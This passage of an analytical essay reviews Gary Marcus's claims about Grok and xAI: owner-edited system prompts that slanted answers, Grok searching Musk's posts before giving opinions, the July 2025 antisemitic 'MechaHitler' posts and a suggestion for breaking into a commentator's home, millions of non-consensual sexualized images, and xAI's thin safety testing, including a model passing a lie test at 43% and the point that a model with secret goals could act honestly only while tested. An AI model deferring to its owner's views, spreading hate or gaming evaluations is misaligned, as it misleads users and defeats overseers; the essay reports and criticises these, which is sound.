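# Gary Marcus on Grok, xAI and Elon Musk's Lawsuit against OpenAI

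## Can Musk make Grok repeat his opinions?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and one of the AI industry's best-known critics. He testified on AI before the US Senate in May 2023 and published the book *Taming Silicon Valley* in 2024. In his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, he repeatedly argues that large language models are unreliable and that governments need to regulate the companies that sell them. Many of the posts are about Elon Musk.

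Musk helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He bought the social network Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and founded the AI company xAI in 2023. Like its rivals, xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an app, but it also replies publicly on X when a user tags it in a post. xAI merged with X in 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the combined firm in February 2026.

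A large language model (LLM), the technology behind both Grok and ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text, called training data, to predict what comes next. After this stage, the model continues text rather than answering it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which the model is likely to follow with a question about Germany. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples of good answers, and often on people's rankings of answers. Finally, the operator places a set of standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every user's message.

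An owner with political views can intervene at any of these points. Retraining a model takes a great deal of time and computing power, but an employee can edit a system prompt, which is a page of text, in a minute. Developers disclose only part of what they do, as Timoneda notes, so an outsider who sees a slanted answer usually cannot tell which step produced it.

Marcus's argument about Musk rests on two premises: that an owner can push a model's opinions toward his own, and that a slanted model shifts its users' attitudes without their noticing. If both are true, whoever owns a popular chatbot has political influence that the public cannot see. The evidence that Musk can slant Grok has grown a good deal since Marcus first made the argument, though the added support doesn't come from the example Marcus started with.

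### The screenshot

In February 2025, the day before xAI announced Grok 3, Musk posted a screenshot of a Grok response attacking The Information, a technology news site. In *Elon Musk's terrifying vision for AI*, Marcus took it as a sign that Musk had built a model that "spouts propaganda in his image". The evidence was a single screenshot from the man selling the product, and nobody else could test the model yet. Marcus was more careful in a note at the foot of his own post, where he wrote that the image was "allegedly" from Grok 3 and that Grok 2's response about the site was much less extreme.

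A week later, users found stronger evidence. When they asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, its reasoning showed an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading it. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, said that Musk had no part in it, and reversed it. So one employee could protect Musk's reputation by adding one line of text to Grok's instructions.

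In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. The phrase refers to the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a targeted killing campaign. There is no evidence for this, but Musk had been promoting the claim. In *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, Marcus treated the replies as a sign that Musk was still trying to make Grok say what he wanted. In the same post he withdrew his earlier evidence, writing that "Elon may well have faked the screenshot."

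xAI's explanation came on May 15. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. The replies themselves are worth reading closely, because they did not quite deliver Musk's opinion. The baseball reply that Czopek reproduces described the genocide claim as highly debated, and then mentioned that South African courts and officials had dismissed it as "imagined". Whoever edited the prompt had gained control of the subject but not of the verdict.

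By June, Marcus was reporting that nobody had managed to replicate the February output. He had asked Grok 3 the question that morning and received something close to the consensus view of The Information. His explanation was that LLMs need so much text that every developer scrapes nearly all of the same internet, so their models end up with much the same opinions. These are mostly bland and, according to several studies, slightly liberal. To make a model stand out, an owner would need special prompting, different data, or fine-tuning that would probably make it less accurate.

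This is a sensible explanation of why Grok 3 disappointed Musk, but it is hard to reconcile with the February post. If shared data pulls every model toward the middle, a propaganda machine is harder to build than Marcus had suggested. He drew the opposite conclusion because Musk had just announced that he would change the data.

### Prompts, searches and voting advice

Musk was able to change one of Grok's answers by the next day, without waiting for new data. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports Musk's reply that he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of his. The episode closely fits Marcus's premise, because Musk publicly objected to an answer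 and had it replaced with his own opinion.

The New York Times tested whether this was a pattern. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, through xAI's interface for programmers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how they repeated the test with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had by July 11 moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

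Musk was complaining at the time that Grok was too "woke", so those leftward moves were the opposite of what he wanted. A prompt can change a model's answers a lot, but it affects all of them at once, and some shift in the wrong direction. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added instructions to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Soon afterwards, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Within days it also posted praise of Hitler, and xAI took it offline for a time.

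After xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, users noticed that the model searched X for Musk's posts before answering some contentious questions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its visible reasoning included a search of Musk's account for posts on the subject. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that called for this. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company. The company then changed the prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version of the Grok 4 prompt that instructs the model to represent the identity it already knows, regardless of search results about Grok. If xAI's account is right, a model can defer to its owner without being told to, simply because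 its training data records who the owner is.

Later measurements put Grok to the right of its competitors, though the results are somewhat noisy. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −7.8, while the other seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok's answers varied so much between scenarios that its average is statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

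Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, using scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, Grok 3 shifted its answers toward the user's politics for both liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3 still did so for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Users would not see this rightward change between releases, because each sees only the answers given to their own side. But agreeing with conservative users is not the same as repeating Musk's opinions. Models that learn from human ratings tend to flatter their users, and on abortion Grok 4.3 did this only for conservatives.

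Models can diverge politically, rather than all cluster near the middle, when a question forces a choice. In the weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio under the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Even in heavily Democratic districts, Grok recommended the Republican in 47 of 72.

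It is less clear that Musk caused the split. OpenAI's model was the more lopsided of the two, so a partisan result alone doesn't show that an owner interfered. (OpenAI objected that the test used its interface for developers and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.) Much of Grok's lean seems to have come from web search. Its search results included X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. The researchers also found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests. Marcus's posts focus on training data, but an owner could also influence a chatbot's answers through the sources it retrieves just before answering,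 and Musk owns X, one of Grok's main sources.

### Rewriting the data

In June 2025, Marcus was alarmed by Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite the whole body of human knowledge and correct its supposed errors, and then to train the next model on the result. Musk also asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. The replies that Czopek lists include claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Marcus compared the project to *1984*, but doubted that it would work, because the internet is too large to rewrite by hand, automating the job to Musk's satisfaction would be hard, and a model trained on doctored text might do worse on ordinary tests of ability.

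In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model, with about 885,000 articles. It is not a training corpus, but it is the closest thing to the rewriting plan that outsiders can inspect. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all the articles to compare them with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). The paper cites an earlier review of 1,800 heavily edited entries, which found Grokipedia's versions highly derivative of Wikipedia's.

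Grokipedia is slanted, but it doesn't simply follow a party line. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and Grokipedia, using a classifier, a program that estimates for each sentence how likely its author is to support conservatives or liberals. Wikipedia's biography of the Ohio governor Mike DeWine says that he signed an abortion ban. Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins by describing him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability that the author is a conservative rises from almost zero to almost one.

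In the February 2026 sample Grokipedia moved 89% of Republican biographies to the right of Wikipedia's. For Democrats the share was 53%, and the average shift was practically nil. The authors then matched the politicians to their voting records in Congress. As a politician's record becomes more conservative, the apparent conservatism of the biography rises about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' pages therefore move left. One possible reason, the authors suggest, is that the model writes up each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. (The classifier cannot fully separate taking a side from describing one.)

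They also checked whether the text favored Musk's own interests. America PAC, Musk's political spending group, had put at least $100,000 into the races of 27 of the Republicans. Their pages shifted right by 0.172 on average, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable races without the group's money. That gap is well within chance, so it isn't evidence that the encyclopedia helps Musk's candidates.

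Musk may not have much of a working encyclopedia either. None of Grokipedia's roughly six million articles changed between April 24 and early August 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. Marcus's guess that the project would be harder than Musk expected looks right so far. But AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its slant can reach people who have never used Grok.

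### Whether users' minds change

Marcus bases his claim that a slanted model shifts its users' views on research from Mor Naaman's laboratory at Cornell Tech, whose early results he had already described to the Senate. In the first experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an autocomplete tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

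People whose tool favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that side in their writing. Afterwards, 45% of them said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, which is small but not trivial for a six-minute task. Only 30% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the tool argued against their own view, and only 10% noticed when it agreed with them. The team also tried fine-tuning the model to hold an opinion, but this did not work as consistently as adding a sentence or two of hidden prompt. This is one more reason to think that changing the prompt is the easier way for an owner to influence a model's opinions.

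Marcus's February post quotes the follow-up study and reports it fairly. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) covered 2,582 people and topics such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. *Science Advances* published it in March 2026. Attitudes moved by almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference.

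That set-up is quite different from Grok. Every participant wrote about the topic being studied while one-sided text appeared as they typed, and answered the survey in the same sitting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to what Marcus fears. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

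Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. The covert effect may be smaller partly because people seldom bring up any given economic policy with a chatbot, but that is also true of Grok users. A slant on every political subject might have a larger total effect, and the experiment can't rule that out. Naaman argues that small effects can matter because 20,000 people in Pennsylvania can decide an election. One percent of that state's voters is about 70,000, but changing someone's vote is much harder than slightly changing their opinion on one policy.

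*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers similar evidence. In its experiments, models instructed to argue a side persuaded people, but the natural lean of models giving information in their usual manner had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

The recent evidence on open persuasion is more alarming than anything Marcus cited. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems, including Grok, with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test with real money, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence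 in the pound compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people largely couldn't tell which claims were accurate. The effects also faded. Among people the team contacted again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude, much as Marcus does, that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Musk's company may be the least well placed of them to do so. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments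 with 19,145 people that Grok was the least persuasive of the models from four leading developers.

These experiments all involved people who had agreed to talk with an AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no sign yet of AI moving opinion on any scale outside the laboratory. Marcus could fairly reply that influence nobody notices leaves no sign, and that only the clumsy manipulations of Grok came to light, but this isn't evidence that Grok has changed people's opinions. The experiments do leave out Grok's replies on X, which reach people who never asked it anything, often with a verdict on whether someone else's post is true. Because those replies are public, they also exposed the "white genocide" prompt.

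## The July 2025 antisemitic posts and Marcus's estimate of extinction risk

Two months after the "white genocide" replies, Grok's public account on X started praising Adolf Hitler. The earlier episodes had suited Musk's views or reputation, but nobody seems to have wanted this one. Marcus took it as evidence for his second argument, that xAI cannot reliably control its own model. Within about a week he had raised his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, from almost nothing to about 3%.

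### From the July 4 weekend to July 15

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that a prompt change that weekend allowed politically incorrect claims only "as long as they are well substantiated".

On July 8, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. When users tagged Grok, it called the account's owner a radical leftist and applied an antisemitic meme, "Every damn time", to the surname. When someone asked which 20th-century figure would deal with the problem best, Grok named Hitler. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and wrote rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said that it would report xAI to the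 European Commission.

Grok didn't behave like this consistently. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video by a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, describes Grok praising Hitler when users baited it, then calling him a genocidal monster in a follow-up. Users shared the worst answers. Because Grok draws on live posts from X, it may then have picked up posts about its own behavior and produced more answers in the same role. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. California time.

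xAI launched Grok 4 the following evening. No one mentioned the posts during the hour-long demonstration, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) pointed out. Musk had said separately that Grok was too eager to please, and later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer.

xAI gave a fuller account overnight on July 11–12, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, a code update had accidentally added a set of discarded instructions to what Grok read before replying on X. They stayed there for 16 hours. To find out which of them mattered, xAI's staff ran ablations, meaning that they took lines out and tested whether the bad replies went away. They ended up blaming three:

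- Grok tells it like it is and is not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat what the post already says.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to drop its usual values when an outrageous answer would be more engaging. The instruction about tone also made it go along with whatever other users had written earlier in the thread, including hate speech, so Grok was following its instructions when it imitated neo-Nazis in a thread full of them.

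xAI published no results from these tests, and there are reasons to doubt that the three lines are the whole story. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, written before xAI's explanation, considered the weekend line about political incorrectness and was very confident that it would have done nothing similar to ChatGPT or Claude. Mowshowitz suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model. The same post reproduces an earlier exchange in which Grok told users that Jewish executives dominate the big Hollywood studios and that critics blame them for subversive content. If that exchange came before the code update, as the order of the post suggests, Grok was already going wrong.

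The model's role is also uncertain. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and that its other services were unaffected. Mowshowitz, too, had heard of problems only with the public account, not the private app. But 80,000 Hours cites "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly switched the account to a new reasoning model that weekend.

Marcus's essay treats the posts as part of the "train wreck" of Grok 4's release. This conflates two events, since the July 8 posts came a day before the launch and xAI attributed them to discarded instructions. But Grok 4 also gave Hitler-related answers. Marcus includes an example from Grok 4 Heavy, the most advanced version, and xAI explained the cause of such answers on July 15. When a user asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and repeated it. Publicity about the earlier posts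 had thus helped to cause the new failure. Willison (2025) found that xAI's fix included a new instruction in the prompt to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past versions.

### Eleven conditions and 3%

Marcus's *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* lists eleven things that someone might need in order to "really screw up the planet". Six are about power: reach across the whole world, influence over what people read and hear, followers who will justify almost anything, leverage over governments, a physical presence in many countries, and a desire for military contracts. Two are about technology: an AI with enormous power (though not necessarily much intelligence) and poor control over it. The rest are about character: impulsiveness, disregard for norms, and either malice toward humanity or reckless indifference.

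Marcus then names Musk. He doesn't go through the list item by item, but some items clearly fit, since Musk owns a social network and has many devoted followers. The tens of billions of robots Musk hopes to build would provide the physical presence. Most of the essay is about control and indifference. At the Grok 4 launch, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Marcus took this as an admission that Musk doesn't know how to control his own AI. The remark is flippant about catastrophe, which supports the charge of indifference. But Musk was talking about what AI will do to humanity, not about whether xAI can control Grok.

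In May 2025 Marcus told Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, that the chance of extinction was low because humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. An AI disaster might kill many of them, he argued, but hardly all. Outright doom seemed "vanishingly unlikely" to him then, but in July he put the chance at "maybe 3%".

That figure is Marcus's judgement, not a calculation from the eleven conditions. He doesn't attach probabilities to them or claim that a person who met all of them would probably cause extinction. He gives these reasons for keeping the estimate low. Humans are as resourceful and diverse as before. Musk has almost no chance of producing a billion robots this decade, and his political capital is shrinking. Grok is a long way from artificial general intelligence and couldn't plan a takeover. There is still time to find better ways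 of aligning AI, or to take LLMs out of military systems, and Musk might go back to worrying about the risks.

Some of these reasons mean that, by Marcus's own account, Musk did not yet fully meet the conditions on the list. Without the robots, he lacked the physical presence they were supposed to provide, and with less political capital he had less leverage over governments.

If "vanishingly unlikely" meant one in a thousand, then by Bayes' rule, raising the estimate to 3% in July would take evidence about thirty times as probable in a world headed for extinction as in a world that isn't. Offensive posts from a badly instructed chatbot are much weaker evidence than that, because a careless company would produce them in either world. Most of the conditions about power also held in May, when Marcus thought extinction vanishingly unlikely. The more charitable reading is that he had noticed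 a new route to disaster. His earlier estimate rested partly on the view that an AI was unlikely to become malicious any time soon, and in July he decided that a reckless owner with a badly controlled AI might be enough. Noticing an overlooked possibility can justify a large increase, but how large depends on how plausible the route is, and the essay doesn't say much about how it would lead from regional disasters to the death of everyone.

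Marcus's 3% is low by the standards of the industry, as he says himself. Musk has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10% to 20%, in an interview that 80,000 Hours quotes. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. These estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Marcus gives no time limit and the two men describe different risks. Hubinger's concern is that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, whereas Marcus's scenario doesn't need a very intelligent system.

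### Trial and error

Marcus inferred from xAI's explanation of the July 8 posts that the company aligns its models mainly by trial and error. The explanation alone is weak support for this. Ablation is an ordinary way to find a fault after something breaks, and xAI said that it normally tests changes to the X bot before release, including with simulated attacks. No developer can work out from first principles how a new prompt will change a model, so they all have to try it and see. The important thing is whether they do so before release.

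What Musk and xAI did afterwards supports Marcus better. According to 80,000 Hours, Musk announced soon after Grok's return that he had spent several hours on a prompt that would avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler, and was giving up. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes explicit instructions in the system prompt as the company's main safeguard against deception and political bias. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), its policy for handling serious risks, says that Grok's exposure to the public on X helps the company find risks, because staff can watch what happens and respond quickly. This is fairly close to a policy of letting the public find the errors, though xAI also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and filters what users type.

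Marcus also makes the broader claim that training data alone cannot align a model, and that a system would have to represent moral principles and reason about them. The July 8 posts are an awkward example of this, because xAI attributed them to written instructions. xAI also reported that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the prompt contained a written refusal policy, and that the model visibly reasoned about the policy before deciding whether to refuse. This somewhat resembles what Marcus says is missing, although it worked less well in practice than xAI's figures suggested.

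### Offensive speech and extinction

Grok's insults couldn't cause mass deaths, and many people who worry about extinction consider this kind of failure a brand safety issue. They think a model's danger comes from what it can do, so a polite model that can design a virus is a bigger problem than a rude one that can't. I think they're right about the words themselves. On July 8, Grok did more familiar kinds of harm by spreading antisemitism and giving users suggestions for breaking into Stancil's home.

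The posts are more relevant as evidence about the company. Someone at xAI changed live code by accident, nobody noticed until the next morning, and users could steer the model however they liked. 80,000 Hours calls the incident a warning shot, because the same carelessness would matter much more with AI agents that act on their own. This argument is reasonable, but it directly supports only one of Marcus's eleven conditions, the one about poor control.

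Grok 4's safety tests are much closer to the subject of mass death. They came out six weeks after the model did.

### The missing safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card or model card, the document in which AI developers usually describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. Although xAI had committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments, it published no such document at launch. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and asked whether xAI had run its tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made similar criticisms, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both work for competitors of xAI, which Marcus acknowledged in Marks's case.

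Marcus concluded that xAI had either skipped the standard checks or done them poorly. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports a partial answer from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI. Hendrycks said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

The model card, published on August 20, largely answered Marks's question about safeguards. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 got 60% to 71% of the questions right, depending on the version, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons. With its safeguards in place, Grok 4 still complied with 14% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a test that asks a model to carry out malicious tasks using software tools. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the requests in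 the company's own set of harmful requests.

The watchdog site AI Lab Watch disagreed in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, reporting that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch. After the card came out, the model still complied with a request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. It stopped about a week later. The site also reported that xAI had quietly deleted a paragraph about tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had found that without safeguards Grok 4 could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models.

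xAI's test for loss of control was weaker still. It used MASK, a set of questions that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI required a lie rate below 50%, and Grok 4 passed with 43%. AI Lab Watch objects that a model with secret goals could score well by behaving honestly during tests, so even a much stricter limit would reveal little about the risk of losing control.

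xAI has published more since then, though not reliably. It wrote in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it had evaluated that model before release, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and manipulation. In July 2026 the company released Grok 4.5 with no card, according to Forkast, though SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* now exists. (SpaceXAI is a newer trading name of xAI.) SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has sections on child safety, weapons and jailbreaks, but gives its primary purpose as describing what the model can do.

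The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, gave xAI an F in July and moved it from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure for stopping a release after a failed test. The institute campaigns for stronger safety measures, and its panel grades every company harshly; Anthropic came first with a C+. Still, a year after Marcus's essay, his complaint about xAI's practices is better supported than his 3% estimate of extinction risk.

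### Voluntary promises and binding rules

Marcus proposes regulation as the remedy. He quotes Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor, who argued that xAI's conduct showed why voluntary safety standards are not enough. Marcus himself calls for liability, auditing, malpractice standards and international treaties.

The US government became an xAI customer soon after the posts. On the morning that Marcus was drafting the essay, the Washington Post reported that the Defense Department had begun using Grok. Cooper (2025) puts the contract at $200 million. The department had signed similar agreements with three other AI companies, and when critics raised the Hitler posts, it replied in effect that the output of every such system is questionable, according to 80,000 Hours. xAI did lose a planned partnership with the US government over the posts, 404 Media reported, but by the end of August it was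 working with civilian agencies too. Marcus feared that LLMs might eventually command drones or even nuclear weapons. A contract to use Grok is far from that, but it does show that a public failure of this size did little harm to xAI's standing with the US government.

A larger failure followed within six months. On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and video (The New York Times, *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, 2026). Users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives about 3 million images of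 all kinds between December 29 and January 9, of which 23,000 probably showed minors. In *How Elon Musk Turned Grok Into a Pedo Chatbot*, Silverman (2026) cites one researcher's estimate of more than 6,600 an hour. That rate would produce about 1.9 million over those twelve days, so the estimates roughly agree.

Users asked for the images, and a product that xAI had just launched supplied them, so the images couldn't be blamed on stray code as the July 8 posts could. The company had written in August that its filters for Grok 4 rejected requests for child sexual abuse material, but either those filters didn't cover the new image tool or they failed. xAI promised to monitor Grok on X and respond rapidly in a risk framework dated December 30, when the flood of images had already begun. According to the OECD's summary, restrictions came only after widespread harm and a public outcry.

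Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in many countries opened investigations. In the United States it kept running with limited government intervention, as Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on January 19. xAI wrote its framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which is binding but defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Millions of sexualized images don't meet that definition. A law against the disasters Marcus writes about would not necessarily have prevented the harm Grok did. Preventing that harm depends more on ordinary rules about abuse material and on who is liable for it.

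## Do Grok's results show that scaling has failed?

Marcus also treats Grok as a test of scaling, which means improving a model by adding data and computing power. Musk spent enormous sums on computing power to train Grok. Marcus has long argued that no amount of it would be enough, and he thinks Grok has proved him right. Grok's record counts against several of Musk's promises, but it is weaker evidence about scaling.

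"Pure scaling" is Marcus's term for relying on scaling alone to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable and flexible as a person across most intellectual tasks. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) traces much of the enthusiasm for this approach to a 2020 OpenAI paper, which reported that a model's performance follows a power law, L ∝ C⁻ᵅ. Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power used in training, or compute, and α is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. If α is 0.05, a tenfold increase cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundredfold increase cuts it by about 21%.

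In 2022, Marcus argued that predicting the next word well isn't the same as understanding, so a model could keep improving on OpenAI's measure without getting better at what people want from it. He also argued that the power law is only an observed trend that could stop at any time.

His alternative is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, symbols or computer code. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argues that the two have complementary strengths. Neural networks learn well from examples but often fail on cases unlike them. An equation such as y = 3x + 2 doesn't learn, but it gives the right answer for every x, including numbers nobody has tried. Marcus also wants AI systems to represent structure explicitly, so that "horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" reliably mean different things, and to keep database-like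 records that separate individuals from kinds. He warned in 2001 that networks without such records would overgeneralize, and he regards today's hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, as the result.

### Grok 3

In February 2025 Musk said Grok 3 would be "the smartest AI on the earth", and one of his fans predicted it would be AGI. xAI had trained Grok 3 with about 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Marcus watched the launch and concluded in *Grok 3 Hot Take*, posted that night, that there was "no major leap forward". He had seen slightly better benchmark results, a variation on Tetris that didn't quite work, and a research tool much like OpenAI's.

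Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, had early access to Grok 3. By Marcus's account, Karpathy considered it a contender, though not AGI and not vastly ahead of OpenAI's o3, and found that it occasionally made mistakes in basic math and spelling. In Marcus's own use, Grok 3 described with certainty a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and it couldn't label the parts of a bicycle.

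This is good evidence against Musk's promise. It is less useful as a test of scaling, because Marcus mostly compares Grok 3 with its competitors and with AGI. The relevant comparison is with Grok 2, and there he says only that some results were slightly better. The power law also predicts roughly that kind of modest improvement. With α at 0.05, 15 times the compute cuts the error by about 13%. xAI was also only about two years old, and if buying compute could make such a young company a contender, then compute helped a good deal, even if it didn't put xAI ahead.

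### Grok 4 and Humanity's Last Exam

Musk made larger claims for Grok 4 in July 2025, saying that it had taken 100 times the compute of Grok 2 and was better than PhD level in every subject. xAI's main evidence was a chart of Grok 4's scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Marcus called the chart "one of the most vindicating things I have ever seen."

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the exam, which has 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools, which included running code and searching the web. Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several copies of the model work on a problem, scored 44.4%. The best competitors, Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o3, scored 26.9% and 24.9%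 with tools.

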